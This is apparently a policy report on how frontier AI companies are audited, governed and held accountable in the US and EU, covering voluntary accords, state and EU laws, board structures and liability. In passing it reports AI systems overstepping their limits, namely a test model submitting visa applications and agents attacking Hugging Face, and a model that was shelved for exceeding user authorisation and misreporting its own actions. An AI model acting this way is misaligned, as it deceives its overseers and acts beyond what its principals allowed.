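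The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish it or send it to the government. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Khanna's version would be closer to accountability as Bovens defines it, provided the agency could also impose consequences.

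### Deadlines for hiring, but none for finishing

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

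There is no deadline for the auditor to start or finish. The sequence is also a little odd, because the auditor arrives up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The auditor could usefully comment on the draft standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later be judging its own work. The committee will probably have no audit results to discuss at its first meetings. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second assurance level to take months at least, so a thorough one that begins in January is unlikely to produce results before the spring.

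The work involved will differ between companies. Anthropic already has METR staff on its premises. The Accord accepts an "evaluator", so Anthropic could perhaps name METR and change very little. Nvidia and SpaceX may have more to do, since METR does not list them among the companies that have given it access.

The stated purpose of the controls is also narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". These aims concern misbehaviour by the model, so a company could fully meet them while its staff gave favoured customers access to a restricted model or withheld a list of unfixed flaws in other people's software.

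### Who enforces a "morally binding" promise?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing. He has since assigned the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the Accord. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

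The task force took up its first case before it had a charter. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and the task force responded by telling all AI companies to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but did not specify a punishment. One of them, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

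The companies may still take such warnings seriously, even without a penalty clause. In June they saw the Commerce Department use export-control law to cut Anthropic off from its foreign users at short notice. But this kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a penalty clause, because a company cannot know in advance what will trigger it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are favoring companies they like.

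The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which might include control over who uses a model or might only mean keeping models from misbehaving. The October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The government's voluntary testing is based on Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. If a test goes badly and the company still wants to release the model, officials have to persuade it not to or use some other law. They used another law ten days later, when they issued the order against Anthropic.

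The administration then wrote a framework for the testing and kept it confidential. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the administration's work on safe AI but says that the framework "must be public" and that officials should develop it transparently.

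There are decent reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A developer that knew the test tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might learn which abilities the government cannot yet detect. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as which agencies get access, how long they may keep it, and what they must do with any flaws they find. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a good deal about Zero Energy, including which models failed, so some openness is compatible with security.

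Secrecy also matters because testing gives the government some of the powers involved in controlling a model. An agency with a month's early access to a model that finds zero-days could use the time to protect hospitals, or to collect flaws for its own spying. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell which of these uses the rules allow. Some of the scrutiny also takes place inside intelligence agencies, which publish very little.

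### California's SB 53

The main binding American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains and supports the law's approach. According to the report, companies know most about how to manage the risks, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject: one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives companies' reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI. The field is so small that it would be hard to assemble a knowledgeable group without such connections.

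SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did.

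Two parts of the law are especially relevant to control of cyber-capable models. First, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, including models they don't sell to anyone outside the company. Second, a company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate for a similar right when it assessed Anthropic.

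The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI was speeding up its research would probably fall within the exception, since it matched the company's best guess.

The definitions leave large gaps. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid that a model carried out on its own would therefore be covered, but one that a criminal directed at every step might not be, even if it did the same damage.

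The duty to report incidents has a similar problem. Theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. That is far too late for a cyber-capable model, because hospitals should be warned after the weights are stolen but before the thief uses them. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' behavior met that test.

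Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one AAL-2 audit costs roughly that much. If California required audits but kept the same fine, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to pay the fine.

### Licensed auditors, but no duty to hire one

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

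On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, meaning those a company needs to comply with state law.

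These laws therefore control who may audit, but a duty to be audited has to come from another statute, and SB 53 contains no such duty. Regulating auditors before requiring audits has advantages. Enron's auditors had operated for decades before anyone inspected them properly, while California may have inspected auditors ready when a legislature decides to require audits. But this approach is slow, since the register is still more than two years away and Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 within eight months.

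OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still being developed. About a week after signing the bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

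### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is broadly similar to SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, which could matter because the department already supervises banks and is used to asking companies for internal records. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require an outside audit. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has also inspired a framework in Illinois.

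In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override all of these laws. If it did so without replacing them with federal duties, the Accord would be most of what remained.

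### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any law discussed here. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, ask for source code, and ultimately order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

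The Act does not require companies to hire outside assessors, but companies that sign its code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk. They must do so unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or they look for a suitable evaluator early enough and cannot find one. The second exception may be used often, because few organisations can do this work. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

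This duty requires the developer to have the model evaluated but does not require an audit of the company. The developer chooses the evaluators, and their reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary.

The code's incident rules suit cyber-capable models much better than SB 53's do. The code names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, whether or not a human directs the attack. A signatory must report a serious security breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

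European rules are weaker than California's on internal deployment. The EU AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and a model used only for internal processes can fall outside it. Signatories to the code of practice must also manage risks during development, but a developer that never meant to release a model in Europe could argue that the code does not apply to that model. California's quarterly summaries, though modest, do cover models used only internally.

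The Act would not have shortened ENISA's wait for Mythos by much either. It lets the Commission examine a model for compliance, but gives European agencies and hospitals no right to use one for defence. Since September, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of software and devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. It applies to whoever sells the faulty product, so it does not require an AI company to report flaws it has found in someone else's product.

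Britain relies on advice from its AI Security Institute, which issued a statement on best practice in October 2026. The institute is a research body, not a regulator, and cannot fine companies that ignore the statement. But developers value its tests, which gives its advice some influence.

### How the rules compare

| | Who is covered | Outside audit required? | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the result | Sanction | Access decisions or concentration |
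|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Promised, with no finishing date | The company | Its board committee | None stated | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | No; officials test models | Not applicable | The government | None | Only how long officials test before trusted partners get a model |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | No | The company, if it wants one | Public summaries; state office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Not covered |
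| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No | The company, if it wants one | Public summaries; state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and code | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | The company; the Commission for its own tests | AI Office; public summary at most | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not covered |

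The last column is nearly empty because lawmakers wrote these rules to stop models from causing disasters, whoever owns them. None of the rules gives a hospital the right to an explanation if Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve it. A developer could hold all six powers of control over the only model of its kind and still comply with every rule in the table. Competition law occasionally forces a dominant company to supply a customer, but such cases take years.

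California's SB 53 already requires companies to publish a risk framework and follow it. Without creating a new kind of law, the state could require the framework to include the criteria for deciding who gets access to security-relevant AI capabilities. A company that ignored its published criteria would then be breaking the law. This would not ensure that the criteria were fair, but an auditor could check whether the company followed them.

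### Are promises enough for now?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can act on them quickly. If the signatories keep to the December dates, all six will have hired auditors about three months after signing the Accord. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, is still not in force. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies that resist regulation. Meta turned down the European code but signed the Accord. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

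Nobody has yet completed an audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, so a legislature that wrote detailed requirements today would be guessing, and might fix a weak standard in place for years. A round of voluntary audits would show what auditors need and how much the audits cost. The Accord allows for legislation later, saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

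In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%. Some companies may have guarded their weights well but disclosed little about it, so the scores could understate what they did. The commitments gave outsiders no way to check, and audits are supposed to solve that problem.

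The new Accord may also change less than it seems to. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of its measures or had already promised to. Signatories can choose a lenient auditor, and the Gujarat trial suggests that auditors tend to be lenient when the audited party chooses them. Signatories can also quietly do less if the audits prove expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

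David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replies that existing law already punishes companies that neglect security. He has a point, and existing law covers more than he suggests. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that announced an auditor and never hired one could face a case. California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under existing law, but not until four months later. A cyber-capable model might leave a city without power for a week, and safety advocates object that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

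The Accord therefore seems useful as a first step, but more should follow. By early January, anyone will be able to see which companies have named an auditor. If the companies also publish what the auditor may examine, what is off limits and who will read the report, there will be a stronger case for leaving the details to them. If several announce only that they have hired an auditor, lawmakers could require those disclosures immediately, without first deciding what makes a good audit.

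## Who inside a company answers for these decisions, and to whom?

Under the White House Accord, a company's outside auditor reports to a committee of its own board. The committee can act on a bad report only if the board can overrule the chief executive, and that depends on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX hold enough votes to choose the directors who supervise them. A nonprofit foundation picks OpenAI's whole board, and an independent trust picks most of Anthropic's.

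### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares. Some give their holders a claim on profits, and others give them only votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, owns one Class T share that lets it elect and remove four directors on the company's seven-seat board. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four current trustees, named by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and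 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. A fifth place is empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

Anthropic's seven co-founders elect the other three directors. They jointly own a company, Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to cast its votes. If they cannot agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A votes. Anthropic cannot dilute the 50.1% by issuing more stock. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock but will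 keep the Class F vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | When the power ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No end date, but others can change it |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of most other votes | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | Not tied to the founders' departure |
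| A | The public and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Rises to all ordinary votes once Class F ends |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The founders' power can become more concentrated before it ends. Today four of the seven must agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If only three remained, two people could decide most shareholder votes at a company that investors expected to value at $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once Class F ends, so outside shareholders could not replace them all in one year.

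The rules for changing the trust's power matter more and are harder to check. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from AI Lab Watch, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Needing the employees' support makes this harder than a vote of the founders alone, though perhaps not in a crisis in which the staff are loyal to the chief executive. Three weeks before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Outsiders could read the company's charter, but the agreement was the document most likely to explain how the trust could end.

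### Who could overrule Dario Amodei?

If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, decided to sell the full version of Mythos to everyone next week, the trustees could not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. The trustees can replace their four directors, and a majority of the board can dismiss Amodei. This power is better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute about one launch.

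The trust has a majority on the board only if its seats are filled. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie, so the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three if he opposed them. Anthropic was about to amend the charter for the listing, so the tie-break rule may no longer apply, but an auditor should check for vacant seats as well as read the rules.

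It is also unclear whether the board would hear about a risky launch beforehand. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both. The committee that nominates directors is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires outsiders on this committee but exempts companies that one body controls, and Anthropic has used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, to the committee.

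### OpenAI's power to halt a release

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint or remove all its directors. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power is unusually specific, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have an equally explicit one.

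At OpenAI, a group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates usually makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. OpenAI also writes the policy that governs this process. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting that policy in August, after Astra came close to the threshold for critical cyber capability. Updating rules that a new model has made obsolete is reasonable, but an outside auditor would want to know who approved the changes and whether the old version would have blocked anything.

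Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September, attends the commercial board without a vote.

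The committee has less power over internal deployment. It can demand changes to safety procedures, but its power to halt releases does not apply to a model that OpenAI never plans to release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

OpenAI's history also shows the risk of relying on formal powers. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". The staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, but a board that tried to stop a dangerous model could face the same revolt. Anthropic's trustees might face one too, and employees have votes at that company.

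### Founder control at Meta, Google and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can object to a launch and can legally dismiss him, but he can then replace them. Musk also runs SpaceX and holds a large majority of its votes. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. If Page and Brin agreed, they could overrule him, and nobody could overrule them.

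| Company | Who could stop the chief executive releasing a model | Who could make the chief executive release one | Who could stop its internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | The board | The board |
| OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board | The board; the committee can demand safer procedures |
| Google | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | The board | The board |
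| Meta | Nobody inside, if Zuckerberg insists | Nobody inside | Nobody inside |
| SpaceX | Nobody inside, if Musk insists | Nobody inside | Nobody inside |

The only specialist power in the table, OpenAI's, is a veto. That makes sense for preventing accidents, but it does not help a hospital that wants a model and cannot get it. No safety committee is responsible for asking whether a company is withholding too much.

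The US government has also influenced these decisions from outside. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). An official request can therefore affect a launch more quickly than most of the bodies that companies have created to oversee such decisions.

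### Internal audit

Directors who meet a few times a year know mainly what managers tell them. Internal audit gives them another source. Internal auditors check whether a company's own controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. The profession dates from the 1930s, and most banks and listed companies have an internal audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that checks on AI developers covered the whole organisation rather than particular models or security certificates.

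In their plan, a chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and proposes a list of audits for the next year or so. The board approves the list, which makes it harder for a manager to keep an awkward subject off it. The auditors then work at three levels:

- **Models.** Do the tests of dangerous abilities reflect what a model can really do? Answers are expensive and go out of date quickly.
- **Systems.** Who can reach the weights or an unreleased model, and does anyone respond to alarms? Ordinary computer auditors can do much of this work.
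- **Governance.** Did the right people approve a decision, with the right information? This is the cheapest level, and its findings last longest.

Written policies prove little about how a company behaves in practice. The credit-reporting firm Equifax had documented policies for handling risks and incidents in 2017, when intruders broke in through a known flaw it had not patched. An internal auditor at an AI company might likewise find a sensible rule that two managers must approve any use of an unreleased model, then find in the logs that engineers have been sharing one manager's password.

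Internal auditors can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show an outsider, and they can follow up on their findings month after month. But the company pays them, so critics may say it is auditing itself. Gomez and colleagues recommend keeping auditors separate from the product and safety teams and making staff wait before they audit controls they helped design. They prefer a permanent chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. If necessary, only internal staff would see the most sensitive material.

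Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, which is too slow for AI. Major models were coming out about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote. They suggest rapid reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. These reviews take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

A more basic limit is ownership, because reporting to the board makes an auditor independent of the chief executive only if the board is independent too. At Meta, an internal auditor who disagreed with Zuckerberg would be appealing to directors he can replace. Internal audit can help a willing board govern and give an outside auditor better records to examine, but its findings normally stay inside the company, so the public learns little from it directly.

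### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

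This looks like an internal control working. Staff found a problem, senior people listened, and the company gave up a launch that would presumably have made money. It also fits OpenAI's conduct that summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

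Anyone could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October. The public could not repeat the two tests, because it never had the model. Outsiders also could not see how far below the bar the model fell, whether the bar was the same as for earlier models, whether managers overrode anyone who wanted to launch, or whether OpenAI's staff went on using the model. Jain said that development should be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users. That is the right principle, but shelving a product does not by itself restrict internal deployment.

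The news broke a day before AI executives met President Trump, in a month when OpenAI was short of computing capacity, so cynics might suspect other motives. An auditor would not need to determine the motive to check whether the company had followed its own rule. The test scores, the written threshold and the dated approvals would show that, and the logs would show who used the model afterwards. Outsiders can test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, but without access to its predecessor they cannot measure how much OpenAI fixed.

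### Employees who speak out

Employees may be the only people who know that a control has failed. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or someone senior at the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The company must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give whoever makes a report monthly updates on its response, and normally inform its directors about reports every quarter.

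The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem might not qualify. It also covers few of the decisions involved in controlling a cyber-capable model. Someone who revealed that Anthropic or OpenAI gave favoured customers access ahead of others would not usually be reporting a catastrophic risk or a crime. Anthropic's listing adds one safeguard, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

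Some staff have resigned instead. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports says he called OpenAI's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

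Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious tone in September to warnings and resignations as well as to its security disclosures. It is hard to say how much the departures contributed, because OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Critics who resign also lose their influence in the company and their access to its records, and outsiders get a general accusation that they cannot check. A specific report to a regulator that can demand documents would be more useful, if the law protects the person who makes it.

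### What courts can do

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A court meets Bovens's definition of accountability better than any evaluator does, because it can impose consequences and does not need the company's permission. If the case goes ahead, the state can normally demand internal messages and take testimony under oath. The state could then investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, a question OpenAI had excluded from METR and Redwood's review. But companies often settle, and a judge may keep commercially sensitive documents secret, so the public might still see little of the evidence.

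Liability gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, because they cannot be sure which harms they will have to pay for. It works poorly for harms larger than a company could pay for, and for attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model. It also mostly encourages companies to restrict access rather than grant it. American law generally puts no duty on a business to help a stranger, so a developer is far more likely to be liable for an attack its model carried out than for one that a hospital could have prevented if the developer had not refused it access to the model.

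Shareholders can also hold Anthropic's directors to account in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a patient in a hospital that Anthropic had refused could not. Before the listing, shareholders needed to own 2% of the company to sue, worth about $30 billion at the expected valuation. They now need only $2 million worth of shares. Such a case would be hard to win, because courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

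### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Worry about that pressure is reasonable, because investors who paid for rapid growth may dislike a six-month delay to protect other people's power grids, and a hostile buyer could take over a company whose models can break into networks. Founders who have promised to give away most of their stock have less to gain personally from rushing.

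The same votes protect the founders when they are wrong. Anthropic says in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Frazier calls the choice of the five trustees a gamble on their character, and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. The trust is supposed to be the remaining check on the founders, so the choice of trustees matters more now than it did when investors' votes could affect the outcome.

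Founder control also does not remove pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors, and that it will not slow down on its own. A founder who believes this has a strong reason to hurry, even if shareholders are patient.

There is little evidence on whether founders' voting control makes a company more or less safe. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. But share prices are weak evidence about safety, and founders of promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not explain the returns. The best-known examples of restraint did not depend on founders having a majority. Anthropic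 withheld Mythos from general sale in April, months before its founders got the Class F share, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although the foundation, not Altman, elects its board. Both companies were still private, however, so neither faced pressure from the stock market.

A company can be protected from its investors and still have a check on its chief executive. Anthropic's arrangement does this better than Meta's or SpaceX's, because four founders must agree on the Class F vote and other people choose most of the directors. But the trust's directors may learn of an important decision only after executives have made it. Anthropic could list the decisions that need those directors' prior consent, such as releasing a model with critical cyber abilities, using one internally before its safeguards are ready, or cutting off a hospital's access for more than a day. The founders would keep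 their protection from the stock market, and an auditor could check whether executives had asked for consent.

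## Would government control be better?

Few people inside an AI company can overrule its chief executive. A government could take over some of the chief executive's decisions. The US government moved toward this in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

### From published attacks to secret ones

Most flaws that AI models find are programming mistakes, which a patch can fix. A weakness in a cryptographic method is harder to repair, because it affects every program that uses the method, and moving the world's computers to a new method takes years.

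Anthropic announced its first findings of this kind on July 28. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview developed. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, and for about $100,000, the model reduced the number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The other attack is on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. However, the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Neither attack works against any system in use.

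Outsiders could check these results because Anthropic published the papers, along with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack. It had told HAWK's designers in June and given the US government an advance copy. Checking was slow even for Anthropic. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

The later findings are secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified systems and also breaks foreign codes, told the owners of those systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about cryptography in current use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, in which the NSA wrote of "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two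 other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Both statements can be true, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once a method of attack becomes practical.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies presumably believe the danger is real, because they now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned and at great expense.

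### What the NSA asked for

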